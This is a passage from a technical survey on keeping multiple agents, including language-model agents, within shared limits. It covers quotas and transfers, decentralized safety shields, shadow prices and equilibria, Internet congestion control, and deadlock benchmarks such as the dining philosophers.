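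Fernandez and colleagues tested this trade-off with two agents on grids two squares wide and of varying length. The penalty was 1 for a fast move, which could slip into the wrong square, 2 for a slow move, which never slipped, and 100 for a collision. When fast moves succeeded 60 or 80 per cent of the time, requiring slow moves lowered the total penalty for agents travelling in opposite directions in separate lanes. For agents exchanging corners under the clockwise law, it lowered the total on short grids but not on long ones. Without the clockwise law, requiring slow moves only raised the total, because the agents could still choose conflicting routes.

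The guarantee of α · E is narrower than that of a useful law, which works whatever the other agents do within it, because α · E assumes that the others also follow optimal plans for their own simplified worlds. A language-model agent that obeys every rule but takes a detour could invalidate that guarantee. Fernandez and colleagues suggest extending the calculation to nearly optimal actions, which would cover some of these cases. The method also needs a known model of the environment, and so far it only checks laws that someone has already proposed.

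### Quotas and transfers

A quota applies the same idea to a quantity. A quota of 25 units each keeps the four agents within their budget of 100. Suppose the coding agent needs 55 units today and the other three need 5 each. Their total demand of 70 fits within the budget, but the coding agent has to stop at its quota of 25, so the agents use 25 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 40 units. In general, agents with demands dᵢ and quotas qᵢ use the sum of min(dᵢ, qᵢ).

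Today's demands would fit if the coding agent had a larger quota, but tomorrow the testing agent may need 55 units instead. If the agents rarely have high demand at the same time, the rule-setter could give each of them 40 units. The four could then use up to 160 units in total, so the quotas would no longer guarantee that usage stays within the limit.

Part of the waste arises because agents don't know in advance how much a job will use. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) described a remedy for databases. A transaction sets aside the most it might need, uses what it does need, and returns the rest when it finishes. Suppose 40 units remain and the testing agent sets aside 30. When its job ends, between 10 and 40 units will be left. If the data agent asks for 30 before then, the database refuses the request, because only 10 are certain to be available. If the testing agent then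 uses 20 and returns 10, the data agent can have up to 20.

The record stays open to other users even while a transaction runs for a long time or waits for a person. Microsoft's *JetEscrowUpdate function* documents a related storage-engine operation that lets several sessions apply escrow updates to the same record at once.

O'Neil designed escrow for a single database, which all the agents would have to consult. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) showed how separate sites can shift their limits among themselves without a central database. In its example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 in total. If each base agrees to keep at least 50, each can send away 30 without consulting the other.

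Either base may raise its own minimum at any time, because this only makes the total safer. It may lower its minimum only after the other base has raised its own by the same amount. With an upper limit, such as the compute budget, an agent may lower its quota at any time but may raise it only after another agent has given up the same amount.

Suppose the coding agent has used all its 25 units and asks the data agent, which has used 5 of its own 25, for more. Together they have 20 unused units. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest splitting such slack evenly, so the transfer is 10 units:

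1. The data agent lowers its quota from 25 to 15.
2. It sends the coding agent a message about the 10 units.
3. On receiving the message, the coding agent raises its quota from 25 to 35.

While the message is on its way, the four quotas add up to 90. If the message never arrives, 10 units go unused, but the agents stay within the budget. If the coding agent had raised its quota first and the data agent had then missed the message, the quotas would have added up to 110.

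After using those 10 units, the coding agent can make the same deal with the testing agent and then with the documentation agent. This makes the quotas 55, 15, 15 and 15, which still add up to 100, and the agents can use all 70 units they need. Each transfer involves only two agents, and both can keep working within their current quotas during the transfer.

A bounded counter is a data type that agents can copy, with quotas and transfers built in. Each copy contains a table of how much quota each agent has received, passed on and used. Agents can only increase their own entries, so two copies can be merged by keeping the larger number for each entry. An agent can safely rely on an outdated copy because only that agent can spend or pass on its quota. Any transfers from others that it has missed would only give it more. This avoids the check-then-act failure that occurs when two agents read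 the same meter.

At any one moment, quotas still exclude some safe joint actions. Agents can change which ones are excluded by transferring quota, which takes a message. They can pass on the right of way at the bridge the same way, if the agent that holds it gives up "go" before telling the other. Losing that message does more harm than losing a quota transfer, because neither agent may go until someone restores the right. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina advise a message system that keeps trying until it delivers.

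An even split can also go wrong if the data agent gives away units that it turns out to need an hour later, after the coding agent has used them. If jobs need several kinds of resource, two agents can block each other when each holds something the other needs. Claiming resources in a fixed order prevents this. An even split also ignores which job is more valuable, a problem that prices address.

### Splitting a safety filter between agents

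The same approach works for more complicated constraints if software can calculate which joint actions are safe. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a shield is a filter that checks proposed actions and replaces unsafe ones. For several agents, researchers first used a single shield that checked the joint action and so acted as a central approver. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, NeurIPS 2022) presents a way to divide such a shield into one filter per agent.

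For each situation, the algorithm starts with a single safe joint action, then tries adding individual actions one at a time. It keeps an addition only if every new combination is safe. In the go-or-wait example, it might start with (wait, wait). Adding "go" for the first agent creates (go, wait), which is safe, so the algorithm keeps it. Adding "go" for the second agent would create (wait, go) but also the unsafe (go, go), so the algorithm rejects it. The first agent gets the right of way only because the algorithm considered it first.

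A shield may also need a record of past events, and each agent's filter must be able to update that record using only what its agent observes. Suppose several agents each control a valve and can see the flow of water but not the positions of the other valves. If water flows through an open valve only some of the time, an agent that sees no flow can't tell whether another agent's valve is closed. The algorithm therefore also rejects additions that would leave an agent unsure which state the shield is in.

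Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two agents on grid maps. Each agent could move in four directions or stay still, so the pair had 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.30 of them on average and the divided one 22.07, a loss of about 5 per cent. The loss at the bridge was much larger, at one in three, because agents that are far apart can't collide and don't need a right of way. But the average weights every state of the shield equally, so agents that often meet would lose more.

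In a second test, the agents had momentum and had to brake in advance. The divided shield permitted 20.81 joint actions on average, compared with 21.67 for the central one. No agents with either shield broke the safety rule in any test. Unshielded agents that could not observe their speed and started from random positions broke it 115.7 times per 100 episodes on average.

Dividing the shield had mixed effects on how well the agents did their task. On one map with random starting positions, they scored 80.3 on average with the divided shield and 88.4 with the central one. In the version of the momentum test just described, they scored higher with the divided shield, 80.5 against 70.8. Melcer and colleagues consider the two shields comparable overall.

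The agents don't need the central shield while they run, but someone has to compute it first. For two agents on a grid, the shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and states that could never occur, and its size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. The shield also depends on an accurate model of the environment. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model with "subtle but serious bugs" before they got it right. If a bug remains, the filters derived from the model may all permit the same unsafe action.

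### Looser rules and changing rules

A rule-setter can leave agents more options by looking for a law that forbids as little as possible. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law minimal if no other useful law permits everything it permits and more. In their example, vehicles move between stations on a ring. The simplest safe law makes every vehicle always move clockwise. Their minimal law forbids only two things: staying in place when another vehicle is directly behind, and moving backwards unless the two stations behind are both free.

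Vehicles can now rest or reverse when they have room, so they can adapt if their tasks change. But each vehicle needs sensors for the stations around it, which the clockwise rule doesn't require. Minimality doesn't always determine which law to choose. At the bridge, for example, giving one agent the right of way forbids as little as giving it to the other. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that checking whether a law would still be useful without one of its prohibitions is NP-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as finding a useful law, which is NP-complete.

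Some laws go out of date faster than others as agents are added. The snake path on the robot grid is the same for five robots as for ten, but the size of the blocks between the one-way streets depends on the number of robots, so adding many robots may mean redrawing the streets. Fixed quotas also depend on the number of agents. If a fifth agent joins with a quota of 25, the total rises from 100 to 125. Transfers solve this without stopping any agent, because the new agent can start with a quota of zero and ask the others for units.

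Switching from one safe law to another can be dangerous. On the 2 × 2 grid, the clockwise and anticlockwise laws work equally well, but if red switches to anticlockwise while blue still moves clockwise, both go through the northeast corner and collide. The rule-setter has to stop both agents, give them the new law, and let them move again only when both have it. Changing the law therefore requires coordination that the agents don't need while the law stays fixed. This is harder with language-model agents that read their rules at the start of a job lasting hours, since they may keep following the old rules until someone interrupts them.

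## Prices for a shared limit, and when they settle

A price accounts for which agent would gain more from spare quota, unlike an even split. If every agent has to count a charge for each unit it uses, an agent that would gain little from another unit leaves it for one that would gain more. Neither agent needs to know what the other is working on.

Suppose only the coding agent and the testing agent need compute units today. The coding agent's payoff from x units is 80x − x²/2, and the testing agent's payoff from y units is 60y − y²/2. One more unit is worth about 80 − x to the coding agent and about 60 − y to the testing agent, so each further unit is worth a little less than the one before. Without a limit they would use 80 and 60 units, or 140 in total, but the budget requires x + y ≤ 100.

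### Many ways to divide the budget

A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. The ordinary version assumes that an agent's options don't depend on what the others do, while a generalized Nash equilibrium allows for coupled constraints. If C is the set of permitted joint actions and uᵢ is agent i's payoff, a joint action x* in C is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i,

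uᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) for every xᵢ such that (xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) is in C,

where x₋ᵢ* stands for the actions of all the other agents. Kim (2021), in *Equilibrium Computation of Generalized Nash Games*, traces the idea to the economists Gérard Debreu and Kenneth Arrow in the early 1950s.

In the example, every split with x between 40 and 80 and y = 100 − x is an equilibrium. At (70, 30), both agents would like another unit, but none is left, and neither gains by giving one up. Outside this range, one agent would rather use fewer units. The coding agent would if it had more than 80, and the testing agent would if the coding agent had less than 40, because the testing agent would then have more than the 60 it wants.

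The split therefore depends on which agent moves first. If the coding agent goes first, it takes 80 units and leaves 20. If the testing agent goes first, it takes 60 and leaves 40. The two payoffs total 4,200 in either case, but they would total 4,600 if the coding agent took 60 units and the testing agent took 40. The total is 4,600 − (x − 60)², where x is the number of units the coding agent takes and the testing agent takes the rest.

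The example is not unusual in this respect. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017) note in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* that we should generally expect a continuous range of equilibria when agents act under a coupled constraint. We can therefore infer little about how well an arrangement uses the resource from its stability.

### One price for all agents

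Now suppose each agent subtracts a charge of p per unit from its payoff. The coding agent does best with x = 80 − p and the testing agent with y = 60 − p, so together they use 140 − 2p units. This equals 100 when p = 20, and the agents then choose (60, 40), the best split. A charge set this way is called a shadow price. It also approximates the value of one more unit, since raising the limit from 100 to 101 would raise the best total payoff by 19.75. Agents that belong to one company can subtract the charge when they plan, without any money changing hands.

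The other equilibria correspond to a different price for each agent. At (70, 30), one more unit is worth 10 to the coding agent and 30 to the testing agent, so they would choose that split only if they faced separate prices of 10 and 30. Mathematicians call these numbers Lagrange multipliers. The variational equilibrium is the generalized Nash equilibrium at which the multipliers are the same for every agent, and *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) interprets them as shadow prices.

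The name comes from a test called a variational inequality, which values any change in the joint action at the agents' current rates. At (60, 40), both rates are 20, so a move to another split (x, y) is worth

20(x − 60) + 20(y − 40) = 20(x + y − 100),

which is never above zero within the budget. The split passes. At (70, 30), moving one unit from the coding agent to the testing agent is worth −10 + 30 = 20, so that split fails, even though neither agent could improve on it alone.

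Rosen (1965) proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* that games of this kind have an equilibrium, and gave a condition on the payoffs under which it is unique. With a shared limit, however, the equilibrium is unique only once someone has fixed a weight for each agent. Paccagnan and colleagues explain that the weights determine how the agents share the burden of staying within the limit. If the coding agent has a weight of 3/4 and the testing agent 1/4, the condition is ¾(80 − x) = ¼(60 − y), which gives x = 70 and y = 30. Equal weights give the variational equilibrium. A rule-setter can therefore give the coding agent priority by setting a single number, without ruling on any of its jobs.

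Most researchers choose equal multipliers. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (2026) calls this requirement "a powerful equilibrium selection mechanism". *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) objects that it has become so standard that many works assume it without saying so, although it discards every other equilibrium. Two racing cars, for example, need not share the burden of avoiding a collision equally.

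A common price maximises the total payoff here because each agent's payoff depends only on its own use. If the coding agent's jobs also slowed down the testing agent's, the price of compute units wouldn't include that harm and the coding agent would ignore it, so a common price might not maximise the total payoff.

### How far to move the price

Nobody has to know the payoffs to find the price of 20. It is enough to raise the price when the agents ask for too much and lower it when they ask for too little:

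new price = old price + g × (total demand − 100),

where g is a step size, and the price never goes below zero. The only difficulty is choosing g.

Suppose there are n agents, and each cuts its demand by one unit when the price rises by one, as the two agents here do. If the price is too high by e, total demand falls short of the limit by n × e. The rule then lowers the price by g × n × e, and the remaining error is

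e − nge = (1 − ng)e.

Every round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ng. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so g must be below 2/n. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example, where four agents each corrected by half the gap. The factor there was 1 − 4 × ½ = −1, so their total alternated forever between 80 and 120.

Late information makes the condition stricter. If each adjustment uses the demand from one round earlier, the new error is e(t) − ng × e(t−1), where t counts the rounds. When ng is above 1/4, the price swings around the right level, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √(ng) each round. The swings die out only if ng is below 1, so g must be below 1/n, which is half the limit without the delay.

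The table shows the total demand for three systems with the same step, g = 0.5. In the five-agent system, each agent wants 40 − p units, so the right price is again 20. The price starts close to that, at 22, in the five-agent system and at 0 in the two-agent systems.

| Round | Two agents | Five agents | Two agents, information one round late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 90 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 115 | 100 |
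| 3 | 100 | 77.5 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 133.8 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.4 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 175.9 | 140 |

With two agents and current information, 1 − ng is 0 and the price is correct after one adjustment. With five agents, 1 − ng is −1.5, so every correction is larger than the error it corrects. From the eighth round on, the price alternates between 0 and 50, and the five agents ask for 200 units in one round and none in the next. With two agents and late information, ng is exactly 1, and demand cycles through six values forever.

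A step size that works can thus stop working when someone adds agents, even if every agent behaves as before. A very small step is safe but slow. With two agents and g = 0.05, the error shrinks by a tenth each round and takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. That delay hardly matters on a network where a round lasts milliseconds. If language-model agents take ten minutes each round to reconsider their plans, 22 rounds take more than three and a half hours.

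In real systems, delays also differ between agents. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, studied a network where each link adjusts a price for its bandwidth and each sender chooses the rate that maximises its benefit minus the cost. They allowed delays to be long, unequal and changing, and gave a proof that the system still converges. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, found an error that left one of the paper's proofs incomplete and proposed a repair.

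### Exceeding the limit on the way

Even in the best case in the table, the agents asked for 140 units before the price was right. If they start jobs while the price is still moving, they exceed the budget. They can avoid this by only announcing their plans until the price settles, but then they all have to wait, possibly for many rounds. Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), in *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, say that their own methods leave agents some freedom of choice but also need repeated coordination on the way to equilibrium, because someone has to enforce the coupled constraint.

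A safety margin shortens the time that demand exceeds the limit. With two agents and g = 0.25, the gap between total demand and the target halves each round. If the price starts at zero and the rule aims at the real limit of 100, total demand goes 140, 120, 110, 105 and so on, approaching 100 but staying above it. If the rule aims at 90 instead, demand goes 140, 115, 102.5, 96.25, and is within the real limit from the fourth round. With this margin, the agents settle at (55, 35), which lowers their total payoff from 4,600 to 4,375.

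Starting with a high price does less harm. If the price starts at 40, demand rises from 60 to 80, 90 and 95, approaching 100 without passing it, as long as the step is small enough and the information is current. The agents leave some of the budget unused in the first rounds and lose nothing afterwards.

Neither method helps against an unexpected rise in demand larger than the margin. Suppose the agents have settled at 90 units and the coding agent gets an urgent task that makes it want 20 more at any price. Demand jumps to 110 before the price can react. Quotas are therefore better for a limit that agents must never exceed, though a price can still show which agent should transfer quota to which.

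### Who sets the price

In the simplest arrangement, one program adds up the demands and announces the price. In Arrow and Debreu's market model, as Kim presents it, a fictitious player does this by choosing prices to maximise the value of excess demand, which puts the price on whatever is scarcest. Paccagnan and colleagues use a central coordinator that gathers information from the agents and broadcasts a price. One of their applications is charging electric cars that share a transformer and must limit their combined power draw. Each car has information only about its own costs, limits and contribution to the shared constraint.

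Such a coordinator doesn't approve actions or need to know what any job is for. The agents all still depend on it, but if it stops working, they can carry on with the last price they received, which stays right until demand changes.

Yi and Pavel (2017), in *A distributed primal-dual algorithm for computation of generalized Nash equilibria*, remove the coordinator. Every agent keeps its own estimate of the price and its own share of the limit, and the shares add up to the whole. It exchanges messages only with a few neighbours. In each round:

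1. The agent changes its planned use slightly in the direction that raises its payoff minus the charge, at its own estimate of the price.
2. It compares its estimate with its neighbours' estimates and adds the differences to a running account.
3. It raises its estimate if it plans to use more than its share and lowers it if it plans to use less. It also moves the estimate to reduce the differences between its own price and account and those of its neighbours.

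When two neighbours adjust for a difference between them, one adds what the other subtracts, so these adjustments cancel when summed over all the agents. If the agents use equal step sizes, their average price therefore responds to the total excess, although no agent sees that total.

Suppose the two agents in the example start with shares of 50 units each. Both price estimates end at 20, and the coding agent uses 60 units, 10 more than its share. Its estimate doesn't keep rising, because by then the difference between the two running accounts exactly offsets the extra 10 units, in effect transferring that much quota to it. The agents are sure to be within the limit only once they have settled, so they need a margin as much as a central price-setter does.

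The proof rests on several assumptions. Each agent's extra benefit from its own use must not increase as it uses more. The shared limit must be linear, like a sum. Messages must travel both ways between neighbours, and a chain of neighbours must connect every pair of agents. The game must also be strongly monotone. If F(x) lists how fast each agent's cost rises with its own use, this means that for some positive number η and any two joint actions x and x′,

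(F(x) − F(x′)) · (x − x′) ≥ η‖x − x′‖².

Roughly, an agent's own use has to affect its incentives more than other agents' use does. The compute example meets this condition with η = 1. Yi and Pavel's *Distributed generalized Nash equilibria computation of monotone games* (2017) weakens it to η = 0, but the agents then have to approximately solve a smaller game in every round, which takes more messages.

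Language-model agents will often violate the assumption of diminishing benefits, because many of their jobs are all or nothing. Suppose the coding agent has a job that needs 60 units and is worth 50 per unit, while the data agent has one that needs 60 and is worth 40 per unit. At any price between 40 and 50, only the coding agent runs its job, which is the best possible result. But this leaves 40 units unused, so the rule lowers the price. Once the price drops below 40, both agents start their jobs, the total rises to 120, which exceeds the limit, and the rule raises the price again. This cycle repeats indefinitely unless the rule-setter stops lowering the price after the total first comes within the limit, or lets agents split their jobs into smaller pieces.

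### Improving one at a time

In some games, agents reach an equilibrium without prices by taking turns switching to actions that are better for themselves. Suppose four agents each choose one of two servers, and an agent waits 1 minute for every agent on its server, including itself. If all four are on server A, each waits 4 minutes. One moves to server B and waits 1 minute. A second follows and waits 2 minutes instead of the 3 it would have waited on A. Now no agent gains by moving, because it would wait 3 minutes instead of 2.

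This always ends because a single number keeps track of every agent's improvements. For a server with k agents, add up 1 + 2 + … + k, and then add the results for both servers. The number starts at 10 and falls to 7 and then to 6. Each time, it falls by exactly as many minutes as the agent that moved has saved. A game with such a number, Φ, is a potential game. When payoffs rather than costs are at stake, the condition is that whenever agent i alone changes its action,

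change in uᵢ = change in Φ.

Every improvement by a single agent raises Φ, so the agents can never return to a joint action they have left. If there are finitely many joint actions, the agents must eventually stop at an equilibrium, where no agent can improve alone. The agents don't need to know Φ or aim to raise it.

The agents have to take turns. If all four see that server B is empty and move at the same time, they each wait 4 minutes again. Some games have no potential. For example, if the testing agent wants to share a server with the coding agent to reuse its files, but the coding agent wants a server to itself, one of them will always want to move.

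The compute budget is also a potential game. Since each payoff depends only on the agent's own use, Φ is the sum of the payoffs. If the agents take turns adjusting their use by whole units and never exceed the limit, they will stop. But they may stop at (80, 20), where the testing agent has no room to use more and the coding agent has no reason to use less. Moving one unit from the coding agent to the testing agent would raise Φ by 39, but both agents would have to change at once. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* states that every variational equilibrium of a potential game with a shared constraint is a stationary point of the potential, meaning that no small permitted change improves it to a first approximation. The split (80, 20) is not a stationary point, so it is not a variational equilibrium. To settle on a good split, the agents need something like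 a common price as well as taking turns.

### Congestion control on the Internet

The Internet is the largest system that keeps within shared limits in roughly this way. Computers send data in packets, and many senders share each link. In the 1980s, a sender that got no acknowledgement of a packet in time would send it again. When a link was busy, senders retransmitted packets that were only delayed, which made the link busier. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the UC Berkeley campus 400 yards away fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, described this as the first of a series of "congestion collapses" and reported fixes he had developed with Mike Karels.

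Each sender keeps a window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. While acknowledgements arrive, it raises the window by about one packet per round trip. When a packet goes missing, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the window. Engineers call this rule additive increase, multiplicative decrease. No central program assigns rates, and the network doesn't need to send a special signal, because an overloaded link drops packets anyway.

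The increase is slow and the decrease fast because, according to Jacobson, a network fills up easily and recovers with difficulty, so overestimating its capacity is harmful. He considered multiplying the window when the network isn't congested, but rejected this because the result would oscillate wildly.

He tested the method with four transfers that together could overload the link they shared. Without congestion avoidance, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions, and one transfer got only a sixteenth of the fastest one's rate. About a quarter of the link's capacity went to unnecessary retransmissions. With congestion avoidance, 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions. After a slow start, total use swung above and below the link's capacity by shrinking amounts for about 20 seconds, then stayed close to it.

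The rule also tends to even out the senders' shares. Suppose two senders have rates of 80 and 20 on a link with a capacity of 100, and both notice every overload. One step up takes them to 81 and 21, which exceeds the capacity, so they halve to 40.5 and 10.5. Twenty-five steps later they reach 65.5 and 35.5 and halve again, to 32.75 and 17.75. Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the difference between them unchanged, while halving the rates halves it, so the two halvings have reduced it from 60 to 15. In practice, senders don't all notice the same losses. In Jacobson's test, two of the transfers got 8 kilobytes per second and the other two got 4.5, because older software on the slower pair's receiving machines led to more losses.

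Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, connected such rules to shadow prices. A rough calculation shows the connection. If a fraction q of packets is lost, a window of w packets grows by about 1/w for each packet that arrives and shrinks by w/2 for each one lost. Growth and shrinkage balance when 1/w = qw/2, or w = √(2/q). The window is about 14 packets at a loss rate of 1 per cent and about 7 at 4 per cent. The sender cuts its window as losses rise, much as a buyer buys less when a price rises, although nobody programmed it with a price or a payoff.

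Kelly and colleagues proved that generalised versions of the rule are stable around an optimum for the whole network. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in one direction until the system comes to rest, much like the potential in a potential game. The optimum is proportionally fair, which means that in a switch to any other permitted allocation, the percentage changes in the senders' rates would add up to zero or less. Suppose two links can each carry 100 units, one sender needs both links, and each link has one other sender of its own. The proportionally fair rates are about 67 for each single-link sender and 33 for the sender that needs both, which gets less because it is charged both links' prices.

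Low (2017), in *Analytical Methods for Network Congestion Control*, credits congestion control with keeping the Internet stable while it grew by many orders of magnitude. But the method suits network traffic unusually well. Senders find the limit by repeatedly exceeding it, which is acceptable because a lost packet does little harm and the sender can resend it. An agent that has overspent a budget or sent a wrong email cannot fix the mistake this way.

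Later designs try to react before a packet is lost. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes TCP Vegas, a 1994 design that treats growing delay as a sign of congestion, and names Google's BBR among the methods that followed. Slowing down at the first delays works like a safety margin. But Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end to end congestion control*, reported that fairness and stability were hard to reconcile in earlier price methods based on delay, and proposed a family of methods with both.

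This relies on every sender following the rule. If one sender ignores losses, the others keep halving their windows and it takes the capacity they give up. Jacobson concluded that senders can keep the total within capacity but cannot guarantee fair shares. Only the gateways where the traffic meets have enough information to do that, and he expected them to deal with a misbehaving sender by dropping most of its packets. Guaranteeing fair shares therefore requires a component in the middle that monitors traffic, but it doesn't have to approve each transfer in advance.

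### Language-model agents that report how they would react

A price-setter that knows how strongly the agents will react can choose the right step size. If the five agents in the table had each reported that they would cut their use by one unit per unit of price, the price-setter could have set g to 1/5 and reached the right price in one adjustment.

In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents exchange information of this kind. Each agent sends its neighbours a decision and a "sensitivity", which describes how the decision would change under other conditions. For example, a supplier that orders 120 units might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10 per cent. The sensitivities can be numbers or plain text. The protocol uses a formula or a language model to combine the sensitivities from an agent's neighbours, and updates a few shared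 variables, such as a target inventory or a sustainable quota. The agent takes these variables into account in the next round. When the whole group must agree on one value, the protocol takes the median.

They compared this with agents that shared their decisions and free-form reasoning but no sensitivities. All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and each configuration ran three to five times.

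In a supply chain where customer demand suddenly doubled, sensitivities in text reduced the total cost from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled within 3 or 4 rounds instead of more than 10. Numerical sensitivities reduced the cost to $4,680. With sensitivities, suppliers overreacted less to orders that already reflected someone else's overreaction. A large step and late information cause this same failure in the table.

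The closest case to a shared limit was a simulation in which 12 fishing companies fished the same stock for eight seasons. Sensitivities raised an index of sustainability by 25.2 per cent, and companies with them avoided the 2.5 per cent loss made by those without. The stock still collapsed, having stayed above the level needed for its survival for only two seasons longer than it did without sensitivities. A company could offer to fish less if the others did, but the protocol neither set a binding limit nor charged companies for taking more.

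Twenty agents also had to agree on a time and price for seeing a film. When they exchanged sensitivities, 70 to 75 per cent agreed, after 4 rounds if every agent could talk to every other and 9 rounds if 60 per cent of the connections were missing. Without sensitivities, agreement never exceeded 35 per cent. Chopra and colleagues also report that groups of up to 200 agents converge, but they give the maximum number of rounds as 9 in one place and 15 in another. At 200 agents, exchanging sensitivities took only 3 per cent of the running time. The agents spent 59 per cent of it waiting, because no agent can start the next round until the slowest has finished.

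The exact percentages are uncertain because there were few runs and the model is old, and newer models might coordinate better from free-form messages alone. The protocol also assumes that agents cooperate and report their sensitivities truthfully. An agent that exaggerates how much it needs a resource would shift the shared variables in its own favour, and Chopra and colleagues leave protection against this to future work.

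## Deadlock and collisions among identical agents

Quotas and prices divide a single resource, but when a job needs several resources at once, agents can block each other without exceeding any limit. Suppose the testing agent has locked the database and needs the configuration file, while the data agent has locked the file and needs the database. If each keeps what it has until it gets the rest, both wait forever. This is a deadlock, a state in which every agent in a group waits for something that another agent in the group holds.

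### The dining philosophers

The standard example of deadlock goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, a philosopher needs both adjacent forks, and only one philosopher can hold a fork at a time. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each waits for a right fork that a neighbour holds. Each took a fork that was free, so the shared constraint still holds, but nobody can eat.

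If the philosophers are identical programs without any randomness, no choice of program lets any of them eat. They start in the same state, and each sees a free fork on either side. The same program with the same input chooses the same action, so all five are in the same state after every step. If one of them ever ate, all five would have to eat at once, which would take ten forks, and there are only five. They may put their forks down and pick them up again, but they will all do so at the same time.

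### Ways out

Every remedy introduces some difference between the agents or the resources, which computer scientists call symmetry breaking.

In resource ordering, the rule-setter breaks the symmetry by numbering the forks from 1 to 5, and every agent takes the lower-numbered of its two forks first. In a deadlock, each agent would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one held by its neighbour. The numbers would have to keep rising all the way round the table and return to the starting number, which is impossible. In the earlier example, a rule that everyone locks the database before the configuration file would have prevented the deadlock.

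Having one agent pick up its forks in the opposite order also prevents deadlock. If four agents take the left fork first and the fifth takes the right, the fifth and its right-hand neighbour reach for the same fork. The one that doesn't get it holds no fork, so one fork stays free and another agent can eat.

Random delay needs no prior assignment. Suppose five deadlocked agents each toss a coin to decide whether to put their fork down for a moment. Unless all five tosses match, at least one agent who kept a fork can pick up the one a neighbor put down and eat. The chance that all five match is 1 in 16. The chance that the agents are still stuck after three rounds is about 1 in 4,000, and more rounds reduce it further but never to zero.

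Identical deterministic agents would send identical messages, so talking before acting helps only if something makes their messages differ. Agents that take turns can still deadlock. If all five pick up their left forks one after another, each holds its left fork and waits for its right. Turns that last a whole meal prevent deadlock, but only one agent eats at a time, even though two who aren't neighbours could eat together.

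### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) has language-model agents play the dining philosophers. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and whether the two forks beside it are free. If two agents reach for the same fork at once, the lower-numbered agent gets it. A meal lasts one step, and then the software returns both forks. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. It ends early if every agent holds exactly one fork, which counts as a deadlock even though an agent could still have released its fork on the next step.

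The table shows results for groups of five copies of the same model that exchanged no messages. The first three models ran for 20 episodes per condition, and the other agents ran for 30.

| Agents | Deadlock, acting simultaneously | Deadlock, taking turns | Meals per step, simultaneously | Meals per step, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 0.455 | 0.078 |
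| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 0.437 | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% | 0.303 | 0.048 |

When acting simultaneously, every model deadlocked more often than agents that chose at random. For GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval around its 25 per cent deadlock rate runs from 11.2 to 46.9 per cent. The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large to be chance, since its interval starts at 74.4 per cent.

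The agents often failed while trying to coordinate. In one episode with three copies of GPT-5.2, all three tried to follow a consistent order by taking their right fork first, and they deadlocked immediately. Their rule resembled resource ordering, but "right" means a different fork for each seat, so the rule did not put the forks in any order.

### What changed the result

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with five agents acting simultaneously. They ran 30 episodes each with no change and with one round of messages, and 20 for each of the other conditions.

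| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| No stated goals, only the rules | 100% | 0.000 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before acting | 0% | 0.275 |
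| Instruction to take forks in a fixed order | 0% | 0.733 |

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of message rounds from the effect of their timing. With one round, an agent sends its message together with its action, so its neighbours read the plan only after they have acted. With three rounds, the agents exchange all their messages before acting and can answer each other. Other models also gained little from a single round. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 65 per cent of episodes with it, compared with 25 per cent without, and an early analysis found that its agents often didn't do what they had announced.

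The fixed order gave the most meals, exactly 22 in 30 steps. In this simple version, even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. The rule-setter had already worked out the coordination for the agents, so the result mainly shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash can follow a social law. The meals were also unevenly divided, scoring 0.409 on a scale where 1 is perfectly equal. Waiting at random was as safe but produced just over a third as many meals.

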